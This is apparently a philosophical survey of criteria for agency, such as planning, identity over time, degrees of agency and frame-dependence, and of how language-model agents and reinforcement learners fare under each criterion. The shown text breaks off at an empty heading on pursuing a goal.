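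According to *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), reinforcement learning challenges Bratman's claims that forming an intention ends deliberation and moves a person's reasoning from ends to means. A Q-learner, for instance, keeps revising its estimates after every outcome and never reaches a stage where it considers only the means, yet it can still organise its behaviour over a long period. Settling some matters in advance might help a learner with little time to compute, but that would make intentions useful to it rather than necessary.

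### Unity through action and coherence

Christine Korsgaard thinks that acting unifies an agent. Her paper *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* responds to Derek Parfit, who denies that any deep fact makes someone the same person over time. She argues that even if he is right, a person has practical reasons to regard herself as the same agent as whoever will occupy her body in the future. Even at a single moment, a woman who wants both to stay in bed and to catch a train has to settle the conflict before she can do either, because she has only one body. Much the same is true over longer periods, because she cannot train as a doctor unless she treats next year's student as herself.

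Kohler (2021) explains that, in Korsgaard's later work, agents unify themselves by choosing the principles that guide their actions, which makes those actions their own. The principles are Kant's, which require agents to take the necessary means to their ends and to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. One may object that an agent must already exist to choose its principles. A defender can reply that a living body also exists only by continually producing itself, and we don't think the body must exist before that process begins.

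Shea, in *Representation and Agency* (2026), looks for unity in a system's internal mechanisms. Dennett ascribes goals purely on the basis of behaviour, which guarantees some coherence, because thoroughly erratic behaviour would not fit any goal. But if goals are real internal states, a system could have many that defeat each other. Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep her friends' respect. If she holds back at one moment and gorges herself the next, she undermines her own efforts, so she needs a fairly stable way of trading one goal off against the other. Shea argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms for this, and that they need them more as their ways of pursuing goals become more complex. He also accepts that a good deal of incoherence is normal in people.

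Coherence alone cannot show where one agent ends and another begins, because conflicting goals are a defect only if they belong to the same agent. Two strangers can have opposite goals without anything being wrong with either of them. The mechanisms Shea describes offer a clue to the boundary, since goals plausibly belong to one agent if something in the system weighs them against each other.

### Agents without plans

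Agency does not seem to require planning. Bratman (2000), in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, says that people are purposive agents, but that adults also reflect on their motives, form plans and see themselves as acting over time. This allows for agents that are purposive but do none of these other things. A three-month-old baby who kicks to make a mobile move is acting, even though she has no plans for later in the day.

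Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, describes a pigeon pecking at seeds. The pigeon cares only about the seeds near it, but its pecking adds up to a long stretch of foraging, and the food sustains it afterward. He calls such creatures simple continuous agents, because they persist over time but care only about the present. He conjectures that most or all non-human organisms are like this. That may underestimate some animals, but even one creature that acts without planning is enough to show that planning is a richer kind of agency, not a requirement for it. Korsgaard also counts animals as agents, though she does not think Kant's principles bind them.

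Ferrero then imagines agents that can plan but do not persist. Each exists just long enough to perform one action, yet it understands and cares about what will happen later. Its plans are "ballistic", meaning it can set events in motion but cannot guide them afterwards. To complete a long project, it must rely on later agents to find the plan and carry it out. They may refuse, or help for reasons the planner never expected.

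### The man who acts from notes

Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento* (2000), cannot form new lasting memories, so he hunts his wife's killer with the help of photographs, written notes and tattoos. He might be one person or a series of Ferrero's short-lived planners. Barandiaran and Almendros compare language models with him. The comparison suits a language-model agent with stored notes, since each new run begins with only what the model learned in training and the text the software gives it.

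The case for treating the notes as his memory is that, like memory, they carry information from his past and guide what he does next, and he relies on them much as other people rely on recollection. Some philosophers hold that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if the person uses it this way. The notes are also why his actions form a single hunt. Without them, a phone call one day and a drive across town the next would be unrelated.

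One objection is that notes don't make someone the same agent over time, because anyone could use them. When nurses change shifts, the outgoing nurse writes down what the patient needs, and the incoming nurse carries on. The patient gets continuous care, but the nurses are still two people. Leonard, the man with amnesia in the film *Memento*, has to read and interpret his notes as a stranger would, and he has to trust them. Late in the film he manipulates his later self as he might another person, by leaving a false clue that he knows he will soon forget making up.

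Bratman's work shows why a shared plan is not enough to establish that there is only one agent. He compares one person's planning over time with several people acting together. In both cases, each intention refers to the others, the detailed plans fit together, and each participant expects the others to do their part. He insists that the comparison is only partial, because a person who plans over time is one agent and a group is several. But if the same structure can connect one agent's actions or several agents' actions, finding it in Leonard's notes, or in a model's, does not show whether there is one agent or several.

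Besides his notes, Leonard has the same body throughout, his skills, his memories from before the injury and his desire for revenge, so it is natural to count him as one agent with a damaged memory. A model's weights also preserve skills and habits from one run to the next, but thousands of unrelated runs share them, so we cannot tell from the weights that Monday's run and Thursday's run belong together. We have to rely on the notes for that, which makes the series of runs look more like the nurses. However, each nurse has a life and aims apart from the patient. A fresh run of the model usually has no project that could compete with the one in its notes, so there is less reason to see it as a separate agent that happens to cooperate.

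A stored plan is not automatically an intention. Ferreira (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, that a system can have memory, tools and planning and still lack durable commitments. Bratman's account provides a way to check. Suppose a system has stored the note "keep the old customer numbers". The note works as an intention if, on each new run, the system treats the matter as settled, rejects options that would change the numbers, and reopens the question only for a good reason. If the system instead reads the note and decides afresh each time, the note is only a record of an earlier decision.

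### Four candidates for the agent

Anyone who asks whether a language-model agent persists has to say what they mean by "the agent." Suppose a company gives an agent a week to move customer records to a new database. On Monday the agent writes a plan and starts work. On Tuesday the software restarts, and a new run continues from the saved notes. On Wednesday the company switches to a newer model but keeps the notes and tools. On Thursday it starts a second copy from the same notes to share the work.

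| What the agent is | After the restart | After the change of model | After the second copy starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Same agent | New agent | One agent |
| One running copy | New agent | New agent | Two agents |
| The model with its notes and tools | Same agent | Unclear, because part of it changed and part stayed | One while the copies share their notes, arguably two if each keeps its own |
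| The group of copies doing the job | Same agent | Same agent, if the new copies take over the plan | One agent with an additional member |

Training changed the weights, so if agency depends on a history of learning, as Butlin thinks, the weights carry the relevant history. But they are a poor candidate for the thing that plans and acts. One copy might be drafting a buyer's offers while another drafts the seller's replies. The two copies pursue opposite goals and nothing weighs those goals against each other, so by Shea's standard the weights do not form a single agent.

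If the agent is one running copy, the text it has accumulated since it started is what persists. The agent then has a clear beginning and end, but no single agent carried out the whole week's work, since the one that wrote the plan ended on Tuesday. One could divide the run further, because the model keeps no internal state between steps except what it can recompute from the text.

The model together with its notes and tools best fits how people talk about the agent doing a long job. This system wrote the plan and follows it, and the work it does on Monday affects it on Thursday. But its boundary is vague. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, point out that several agents may use the same model with different or overlapping stores of memory, which makes it unclear whether there are several agents or several views of one system. An agent may also switch between stores as its task changes.

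A group of copies, like an orchestra, can persist after every member has been replaced. It needs something to coordinate its members, such as a shared plan that each copy consults and updates. A shared plan is not enough to make the group a single agent, since people who paint a house together share a plan and remain separate agents. The group is a better candidate for being a single agent if, like a company, it has a procedure for settling conflicts between its members' aims.

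### The argument that language-model agents lack a stable identity

Perrier and Bennett argue that language-model agents are not "normal agents", because their identity is unstable. They hold that an agent must be distinguishable from its environment, keep some continuity within a run, persist across runs, and have a description that does not contradict itself. They treat these conditions as necessary for being an agent. The conditions are not sufficient, since a rock might meet them too.

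They then identify four features of language models that threaten the conditions:

- The model is stateless, which means that it keeps no record of one exchange when it processes the next.
- It picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.
- Small changes in wording can greatly change its behaviour.
- Everything reaches it as text, including its own description, its instructions and reports about the world, which makes it hard to separate the agent from its surroundings.

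Stored notes help, but Perrier and Bennett deny that the notes solve the problem. The notes add to the text the model processes but do not change the model itself. A summary may leave out an earlier commitment, or the software may retrieve the wrong file. Even with a complete record, the model may produce something that contradicts it. Perrier and Bennett conjecture that this instability comes with versatility, because reducing the variation would also make the system less flexible.

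Part of this argument confuses two meanings of "the same agent": having the same character and being the same individual. A man who becomes erratic after a head injury has a different character but is still the same man. Random answers and sensitivity to wording show that a system is hard to predict, which matters to anyone who relies on it, but a single agent could be just as unpredictable. Although the model is stateless, the model together with its notes need not be. The problem of boundaries is harder to dismiss. We know which erratic acts are the injured man's because they are movements of his body, but we have no equally obvious way to tell which acts belong to a language-model agent.

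### Testing for a stable identity

Perrier and Bennett also tried to measure the problem. In *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), they define an agent's identity as the attributes that stay within a chosen tolerance over a chosen period, and they propose five scores between 0 and 1:

- Identifiability is the share of separate runs in which the agent describes itself in the expected way. If 7 runs out of 10 do, the score is 0.7.
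- Continuity is the share of questions about earlier parts of a session that it answers correctly, such as "What ID were you assigned?"
- Consistency is the share of pairs of answers that agree when the same question comes in different words. Four wordings make six pairs, so if three answers agree and one differs, the score is 3/6, or 0.5.
- Persistence compares the agent's account of its identity and goals in each session with its account in the next.
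- Recovery measures how far corrections bring the agent back after a misleading instruction. If the instruction moves it 0.4 from its original description and the corrections bring it back to 0.1, the score is 0.75.

They built their test agents with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, and used another call to the same model to generate each agent's name, role and other attributes. They ran five experiments, each designed around one of the scores, but calculated all five scores every time.

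| Focus of the experiment | Identifiability | Continuity | Consistency | Persistence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalling earlier information | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answering reworded questions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping its identity across sessions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Returning after a misleading instruction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

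Identifiability was 0 every time, which Perrier and Bennett interpret as a failure to state the assigned name and role reliably. They add that this does not show a total lack of identity, since a less strict matching rule could give a higher score. Other measurements showed that in the first experiment, the agent's role and version had drifted far from the original description by the sixth turn, while its main directive and catchphrase stayed fairly stable.

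These results are weak evidence. Perrier and Bennett describe 30 to 50 trials per condition as typical, but their table of scores doesn't give the number of trials or any measure of spread. Every score is exactly 0 or 1, which is surprising for averages. Some experiments compared two conditions, yet each has only one row in the table. In the discussion, Perrier and Bennett say that strong corrections restored the agent in the last experiment, but the table gives its recovery score as 0.

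The formula for persistence has a problem of its own. If d is the distance in meaning between two of the agent's self-descriptions, the score for each pair of neighbouring sessions is

1 − d(this session, next session) / (largest d between any two sessions + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the final score is the average over the pairs. With only two sessions, the distance between them is also the largest distance. The score is then 1 if the descriptions are identical and close to 0 if they differ noticeably, however small the difference. With eleven sessions in which the agent drifts by the same amount each time and always in the same direction, each step is a tenth of the largest distance, so the agent scores 0.9. It gets this high score even if its final description has nothing in common with the original.

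Perrier and Bennett also had the agents choose tools for each stage of a project while another model inserted irrelevant text. The agents usually kept to the right structure, but often scored only 0.4 to 0.7 for choosing suitable tools and describing the stages consistently. In the experiment on separate sessions, agents with a searchable memory planned worse than those without one, although persistence was perfect in both cases. In the experiment on misleading instructions, agents planned well even when their recovery score indicated failure. Agents can apparently plan competently without being able to state their name and role correctly, which counts against making the ability to state them a precondition of agency.

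### Human identity also has outside supports

People also depend on things outside themselves to stay organised over time. They keep diaries and rely on friends to remind them of promises. Their character and beliefs may also change almost completely between the ages of 15 and 60. Perrier and Bennett reply that a human being persists however anyone describes her, whereas a language-model agent depends on a description in text. But they allow that a corporation persists because of stable legal practices. Contracts, accounts and a public register can keep a company the same company after all its staff have changed. A language-model agent could have similar supports, such as a permanent account, a protected store of notes and a log of its actions. If a company can persist through outside supports, relying on them does not disqualify a machine from being the same agent over time.

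On Parfit's view, requiring a perfectly stable identity seems too strict even for people. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) holds that personal identity consists in physical and psychological continuity, which comes in degrees. Parfit thinks a promise may bind someone less if she has little psychological connection with the person who made it decades ago. Likewise, an agent that loses half its notes may be partly continuous with the one that wrote them.

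Copying creates a difficulty that people do not ordinarily face. On Thursday, the company starts a second copy from the same notes, and the two copies then work separately. Both are continuous with the agent that made the plan on Monday. They cannot both be identical to it, because they would then be identical to each other, and they are doing different things. Parfit can say that the description is complete once we know how continuous each copy is with the original. But if Monday's agent promised the company not to delete any records, someone still has to decide whether that promise binds one copy, both or neither.

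## Whether agency comes in degrees or depends on the observer's choices

Enactive writers count the bacterium as an agent, while van Lier and Muñoz-Gil do not. Franklin and Graesser's definition includes the thermostat, and the 2009 definition excludes it. Perhaps only one of these criteria is right, but some writers have given up on a single test and argue instead that agency comes in several kinds and degrees, that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's choices, or that things become agents through how people treat them.

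### A profile instead of a verdict

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the established theories cannot distinguish one AI system from another because, in his view, Davidson's theory excludes them all and the 2009 conditions include them all. He reads the 2009 conditions too generously, because he counts goals supplied by programmers as norms the system generated itself. He proposes a scale with further sets of criteria between the two extremes. One of these is a simple ability to track others' goals, which helps to explain how young children pass some tests of understanding false beliefs. It is hard to see why this ability should make something more of an agent. A spider that lives alone does not need it, and a single scale that included it would rank the spider low however well it hunts.

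Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses five scales, which together make up a system's profile:

- Goal-directedness: there are states that the system seeks in many different situations and tries to keep when something disturbs them.
- Autonomy: the system can start and continue its activity without someone deliberately setting it going. It has more autonomy if it relies on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in.
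- Efficacy: its goal-directed behaviour affects the world directly, without someone else having to carry it out.
- Planning: it can make decisions that depend on one another, or predictions that reach far ahead, in pursuit of a goal.
- Intentionality: it can act for reasons.

Goal-directedness has a minimal and a demanding level. At the minimal level, Dung follows Dennett and asks whether ascribing a goal helps to predict, understand or control the system. A chess program passes this test, but a pocket calculator fails because there is no state it keeps seeking. The demanding level requires the system to represent how valuable an outcome is separately from which actions lead to it. Psychologists test for this by teaching an animal to do something for food and then making the food unpleasant. An animal that acts from habit keeps doing it for a while, but one that represents the outcome's value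 stops.

Intentionality is the most demanding dimension. Dung thinks a system acts for reasons if it can combine its beliefs with different goals, revise those beliefs in light of evidence, and reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether simpler abilities would also be enough. None of the five dimensions presupposes consciousness.

Dung's definitions give quite different profiles for a bacterium and for a reinforcement learner that has learned to play a video game.

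| Dimension | Bacterium | Video-game learner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: it reliably avoids harmful substances | At least minimal: it pursues reward |
| Autonomy | Low: it moves unprompted, but its responses are largely innate | Higher: it plays unprompted and has learned how |
| Efficacy | High: it acts directly on its physical surroundings | Low: it affects only a virtual world |
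| Planning | None | Some: it has learned to give up reward now for more later |
| Intentionality | None | None, unless it can reflect on its reasons |

Dung counts one system as having higher agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this standard, a cat has higher agency than a bacterium, but neither the bacterium nor the learner ranks above the other. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which presents a theory of biological agency, also replaces a single ranking with a partial order, in which some pairs of systems cannot be ranked.

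Some of the scales seem to measure something other than agency. Efficacy, for example, looks more like a measure of power. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has lower efficacy than other people, and Dung accepts that her agency is therefore diminished. But she still acts, as does a prisoner whose jailers undo everything he does. The planning scale also has an odd result. Because Dung adopts Butlin's requirement of learning, a chess program that searches twenty moves ahead using hand-written rules and values would apparently score nothing for planning.

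### What a threshold is for

Dung still keeps a low threshold, holding that a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent. A robot that chooses its movements at random can move and affect things without help, but its behaviour serves no purpose, so it scores zero on every dimension. All living things pass. The thermostat arguably passes too, since it brings the room back to the set temperature after someone opens a window. Above this threshold, Dung describes differences between systems but draws no further line. Someone who thinks that the bird that has learned to eat red pellets acts, and that the thermostat does not, will find the difference recorded under autonomy and planning, but Dung does not say that this difference separates acting from something less.

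Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think losing this line matters. They are replying to John Symons and Syed Abumusab, who proposed in 2024 to study agency in degrees and dimensions, without thresholds, but the reply also bears on Dung. They see a "categorical difference" between a system with some agent-like qualities and a system that has agency. Their evidence is that people behave differently toward agents. For example, the owner of a cat that likes pushing things off tables learns to expect this of the cat and stops leaving mugs there. People rely on machines but do not trust them. If language models were agents like us, we could leave them unsupervised, but if they only have agent-like qualities, we should keep fail-safes in place.

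The examples don't quite support the conclusion. The cat is an agent, and its owner responds with a fail-safe by moving the mugs. Whether to trust something depends on its reliability, understanding and concern for others, and an agent can lack all three. Fail-safes also come in degrees, from an occasional check to constant supervision.

Their own account of agency, which requires a closed loop between an agent's history and its actions and goals, supports a better argument. Cutting one link removes the loop, however strong the other links are. A system with a large memory that never affects its goals therefore differs in kind from one whose memory does affect them. Agency can still come in degrees above this threshold, because the links of a closed loop can be weak or strong. In her earlier paper *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, van Lier (2023) describes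 agency as a capacity that comes in degrees.

### The argument from frames

Dung thinks that minimal goals are objective patterns in behaviour, although one has to take the intentional stance to notice them. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) disagree. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, they argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame, a set of choices the observer makes beforehand. They start from the 2009 conditions but separate having a goal from adapting to pursue it, so an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice by the observer.

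The first choice is where to draw the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. In an example like one used by the physicist Niels Bohr, a woman feels her way across a dark room with a stick. An observer can treat the stick as part of her, because she senses the wall through it, or as an object in her hand. The thermostat may be the box on the wall or the box together with the heater. Abel and colleagues also discuss a learning program that uses a random number generator. If the generator is inside the boundary, the program's choices are partly random. If it is outside, its numbers are another input, and the program may respond to them in a fixed way. Important properties, such as which policy is best, can change with the boundary. But these examples mostly show that the observer chooses which agent to describe, since the woman is an agent with or without the stick. Abel and colleagues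 expect this objection, so they do not base their case on boundaries alone.

Next, the system must be the source of its action. A bird is the source of its wings' flapping, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. For harder cases, Abel and colleagues use Kenton and colleagues' causal test, and conclude that it can identify an agent under one plausible choice of variables and none under another. The result for the thermostat may depend in this way on whether the model includes its design process, though one could also say that the two models describe different systems. The woman is a less promising example, since a model that left out everything her movements affect would contain no agent only because it omitted the evidence.

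Requiring a system to have a goal brings back the problem that even a rock can be described as maximising utility. Abel and colleagues add the case of a broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees", which could be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20. So the observer needs another principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

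Finally, the observer has to decide which changes count as adaptation. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule for responding never changes. The woman turns when her stick hits the wall, and after a few knocks on the shin she also learns to hold it lower. Both adapt if any change in output counts, but only the woman does if the rule must change. A stricter observer could deny that even she adapts, because any learner can be described as following one fixed rule from histories to actions.

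Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame because all four parts of agency do. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

The proof would have to close a gap, because the claims about the parts concern "many" systems or "nearly all" of them, and it doesn't follow that the overall verdict changes from frame to frame for any particular system. In physics, the speed of a car depends on the frame of reference, but whether two cars collide does not. Perhaps the woman with the stick counts as an agent in every reasonable frame, a rock counts in none, and only cases like the thermostat vary.

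### Whether a choice of frame is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues also call the observer's choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying they affect the result. A choice can affect the result and still be better or worse than the alternatives. If we ascribe the goal of 20 degrees to the broken thermostat, we can predict nothing more than if we say it always gives the same output. Ascribing a goal to a working thermostat at least lets us predict what will happen when someone turns the dial to 18. An observer who cares about prediction therefore has a reason to reject the frame in which the broken thermostat has a goal.

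Abel and colleagues partly accept this. They suggest that frames could be chosen for their predictive or explanatory power, but say it is unclear which principles for choosing are defensible. By "arbitrary" they may mean only that the system itself does not determine the choice of frame. That is plausible, but it does not make every frame equally good. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) also makes agency relative to the modeller's choices, but denies that this is an arbitrary effect of the observer, because it compares systems only when those choices match.

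Prediction will not always narrow the choice to a single frame. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants cheese if it would take cheese with olives but not cheese alone, or if it wants the cheese only tomorrow. Looking inside the system does not remove the problem. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss work by Xu and Rivera, who used networks trained with sparse and with dense feedback to train classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. This method requires first deciding that sparse feedback produces goal-directed systems.

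The 2009 account supports a different reply, at least about boundaries. If an agent draws its own boundary by maintaining itself, an observer who places a bacterium's boundary anywhere but at its membrane is mistaken. The woman's body repairs her skin but not her stick, so the stick is outside her boundary. The thermostat has no boundary of its own, so an observer has to supply one, and on this account that is a reason to deny that it is an agent. Abel and colleagues adopt the 2009 conditions but have an observer draw the boundary instead of the agent, so they leave this reply unanswered.

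They could answer that making self-production the standard for a boundary is itself a choice. It is, but enactive writers argue for it, and critics can argue against it with cases such as the patient on a ventilator. Because people can defend or attack the choice with reasons, it does not make agency a matter of taste.

### Agency as a social relation

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, think agency emerges from social interactions in which people hold something answerable for what it does. In their view, it can vary with the observer and the legal setting, and it is a mistake to look for it inside an individual system. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who thinks it is not useful to talk of more or less agency. If she is right, Dung's profiles measure something other than how much agency a system has.

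One study checked six definitions of agents from 1990s AI and robotics for features that anthropologists of language associate with agency. Three features concern flexibility: controlling one's behaviour, designing it to accomplish something, and anticipating how others will react. The other three concern accountability: receiving praise or blame, having a right to act, and having duties. All six definitions imply control and design. Cristiano Castelfranchi's also includes anticipation and duties, but the other five include none of the remaining features. This is good evidence that AI researchers left accountability out of their definitions, but it is no evidence that they were wrong to, since they may have wanted a word for something else.

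Timaite and Castelle also worry that if the public comes to see software as an agent, people may blame the software when it fails instead of the company that sold it. They would prefer society to grant agency openly, through licensing and legal accountability. California has already granted and revoked such permission for self-driving vehicles.

The main difficulty for the view that ascribing agency to something is enough to make it an agent is that people can be wrong about what is an agent. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) compares a witness with a courtroom recording. The two may produce identical words, but only the witness is bound by the norms of giving evidence. Jurors who mistook a hidden loudspeaker for a live witness would not make it a witness by treating it as one. Dung cites research in which superficial features such as physical appearance strongly influence whether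 people ascribe mental states to AI systems. On this view, people who ascribed agency to a system because of such features could not be mistaken.

A defender could compare agency with money. A banknote is money only because a community treats it as money, yet one person can still be wrong about whether a particular note is genuine. Similarly, a community's standards could correct an individual who blames a loudspeaker. But then the whole community cannot be wrong, and Timaite and Castelle seem to need it to be capable of error. They write that language models are agents only for the researchers who ascribe deception and scheming to them, and they compare these researchers with the diviners of the Azande, a people of Central Africa, who looked for the hidden agent behind a misfortune. The comparison works as a criticism only if such a search can identify an agent where none exists, even when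 everyone in the community accepts the method.

Their own list of features also includes capacities, such as anticipating others' reactions or answering a question about what one did. Whether something has these capacities is partly a fact about that thing, which is why a lawyer can cross-examine a witness but not a recording. Some agents also have no society to hold them answerable, as with the animals that foraged and fled long before there were people to praise or blame them.

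Tollon (2023), in *Artificial Systems*, similarly holds that agency is something we ascribe, because we are interested in whether the agent is responsible for its actions. That is sometimes our interest, but a two-year-old who pushes a cup off the table has acted, even though nobody holds her responsible in the way they would an adult. It seems better to treat responsibility as a separate question from agency. The relational view is right that people have to decide who will be held responsible for the damage a machine does, and that they can't settle this by measuring the machine.

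### Choosing a criterion by its purpose

People ask whether something is an agent for different reasons, and the reason can help them choose a criterion. Van Lier illustrates this with two rankings of artificial agents. The philosopher Sven Nyholm wanted to know who is responsible when an automated system injures or kills someone, so his levels depend largely on supervision. A system near the top follows principles while a supervisor can stop it or take control, and one at the top can understand criticism and then defend or change what it does. Van Lier wanted to know when an AI system could do science. A system at her lowest level explores haphazardly and learns the regularities of its surroundings. Systems at the next level form hypotheses, those above them compare their work with others', and those at the top make contributions that other scientists accept. A laboratory program that made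 accepted discoveries under close supervision would reach the top of van Lier's ranking but not Nyholm's.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) selects three dimensions of agency for use in regulation: how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates, and how long it persists with a goal. A bacterium's inability to reflect on its reasons matters when Dung compares minds, but a regulator may care more about whether a program keeps pursuing a goal after its user has lost interest.

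The same event can raise several of these questions at once. Suppose a self-driving car brakes late and hits a parked van, and another driver wants to predict where the car will go next. For her, it is enough that assuming the car has a destination predicts its turns better than a list of its reactions does, which she can check at the next junction. Whether the car has ever learned anything doesn't matter to her.

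An engineer who wants to explain why the car braked late needs to know whether it learned to do so because late braking earned more reward in training, or whether someone entered the wrong stopping distance. A criterion based on learning or on the causal test suits her question. She can change the reward, retrain the system and see whether it brakes earlier.

A court deciding who is responsible after a self-driving car damages a van has to ask who had control, who can give reasons and respond to criticism, and who can pay for the damage. Ascribing a destination to the car doesn't help answer these questions, however well it predicts the car's turns.

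Choosing a criterion by its purpose does not make the answer a matter of taste, because each of these people can still get it wrong. The driver's prediction may fail, retraining may make no difference, and the court may blame someone who had no control. The driver can treat the car as an agent while the court does not, without contradiction, as long as each says what the judgment is for.

Some philosophers will still want to know which of these criteria captures what agency really is. Dung stays neutral on whether an account's usefulness is evidence that it describes something real or is all that one can ask of it. His neutrality is reasonable for comparing systems, but it doesn't answer the original philosophical question of how doing something differs from undergoing it. That question has a purpose too, and failing to distinguish the queen's act of poisoning from the later twitch of her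 hand counts against any criterion.

An argument can go wrong if its purpose changes halfway through. For example, the car's manufacturer might show that the software pursues destinations and conclude that the software should take the blame for what happened to the van. But pursuing destinations is the driver's criterion for agency, and the court needs to decide who is to blame.

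## How present systems fare under each criterion

The table below shows how three kinds of system fare under the main criteria: a language model that answers one prompt, a language-model agent that works for hours or days with tools and stored notes, and a reinforcement learner that keeps learning while in use. The verdicts in the last column are for a simple learner, such as a Q-learner that keeps adjusting its estimates. "Disputed" means that the verdict depends on a choice about which reasonable people disagree.

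| Criterion | Language model answering one prompt | Language-model agent with tools and notes | Reinforcement learner that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| It acts from beliefs, desires and intentions | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| The effects of its actions return to it | Disputed | Met | Met |
| It maintains itself | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| A goal predicts its choices | Disputed | Partly met | Partly met |
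| It would act differently if its actions had different effects | Disputed | Partly met | Met |
| It has learned from the consequences of its actions | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
| It is still learning | Not met | Disputed | Met |
| It forms new goals from its own history | Not met | Disputed | Disputed |
| Its earlier plans settle its later choices | Disputed | Partly met | Not met |

People power and repair the machines that all three systems run on, so none of the systems maintains itself. Every entry in the first row is disputed because philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief or a desire.

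Most disputes about the single-prompt case depend on whether the whole answer or each fragment of text counts as an action. If each fragment counts, a reasoning model may perform thousands of actions before it answers. It can also set out a plan in the first paragraph and follow it in the tenth.

It is unclear how the causal test applies to a model with frozen weights. Such a model cannot detect on its own that its answers have begun to have different effects, but it may respond well if the prompt mentions the change. People also adapt when someone tells them about a change, so it is unclear why a model should have to detect it without help.

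The Q-learner makes no plans, and attributing a goal to it predicts its choices poorly until it has learned something. It is less clear whether it forms new goals. Once it has learned that a door leads to a chest, it heads for the door, but reaching the door may be a new goal or only a new means to its old one.

### The model and the software around it

The first two columns differ mainly because of the software around the model. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on AI agents, describe such a system as

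S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model and E is the environment it acts on. H is the harness, the software that assembles the model's input, stores its notes, offers it tools and restarts it after errors. U is the person or institution that gives it a goal and the authority to act. Their example is SWE-agent, which gives a language model its own set of commands for searching, editing and testing code. Changing those commands can change how well the system works while the weights stay the same.

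When the effects of a language-model agent's actions return to it, they return to the model and harness together. The verdict on past learning, however, does not depend on the harness, because learning before use shaped the weights, which are the same in both columns.

That verdict is "partly met" because developers train language models in more than one way. Butlin excludes models that have only learned to predict the next word, because their outputs had no consequences during training. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, such as rewarding a model when the code it writes passes a test. If the task takes many steps, the model's early outputs affect what it faces later, and training can favour outputs for their later effects. Outsiders usually cannot tell how much of a model's behaviour comes from each kind of training.

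### What persists in a long-running agent

People often call an agent "persistent" without saying what persists. Zhu and Cai distinguish several things that can persist, each relevant to a different question about agency.

| What persists | Example | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | A chatbot's input still contains your earlier messages | Whether effects return to the system |
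| The task | A coding agent resumes its work after an interruption | Whether plans connect its actions |
| Memory of episodes | A character in a simulated town retrieves a record of an invitation | Whether its own past shapes what it does |
| Stored skills | An agent reuses a program it wrote for an earlier problem | Whether it has learned |
| The changed environment | Files stay deleted and goods stay on the shelf | Whether its actions have lasting effects |
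| Authority | A scheduled agent's password still works next month | Who is responsible for it |

Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, stores skills as code. It writes code for a task, runs it, repairs it in response to what happens in the game, and keeps the working version in a library. This is closer to learning from consequences than keeping a diary is, because the result of an attempt determines what the agent stores.

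One kind of persistence does not guarantee another. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models ran a simulated vending-machine business. The conversation continued from day to day, but the software condensed it when it grew too long, and only a notebook was sure to survive intact. The stock stayed in the warehouse whatever happened to the conversation or the notebook, so an agent that forgot ordering 500 cartons of milk would still have to pay to store them.

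Unlike the rest, authority, such as holding a password, does not make a system an agent under any criterion in this report. It still matters in practice, because a scheduled agent may keep changing a live system after the rules or the people affected have changed. Zhu and Cai conclude that there is much stronger public evidence that agents can complete bounded tasks than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months.

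### What deployed systems update in use

Four parts of a language-model agent can change during use: its current input text, stored notes, tools and weights. The input changes at every step, but most of it disappears when a session ends. Notes last longer. For example, coding assistants read files of standing instructions that the user or the assistant can edit. Some agents also write small programs and keep them as tools.

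The weights of present systems seldom change after deployment, partly because training on new experience can damage a model's existing abilities, and partly because it is often unclear what a model should learn from a long piece of work. One exception is Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant. It has used reinforcement learning on data from its users' sessions to update its Composer model, sometimes every five hours.

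Even then, each copy of Composer runs on frozen weights between updates. Learning from use happens in a larger system that includes the copies, the training process and the engineers who decide what to reward. A copy that makes a mistake may finish its job before the corrected weights arrive. Kenton and colleagues treated the thermostat similarly, attributing adaptation to the thermostat together with the process that produced it. The last column of the table therefore describes few language-model products, and applies more readily to small programs whose weights or estimates change after every action.

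Whether an agent with frozen weights and a notebook is still learning depends on whether the notes count as part of its mechanism. The case for counting them is strongest when they record what went wrong and change what the agent does next. In Reflexion, a system Zhu and Cai discuss, a language model writes comments on its failed attempts and does better on later ones, though its weights don't change. If the notes count only as temporary state, the same agent has followed one fixed rule all along.

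### Pursuing a goal

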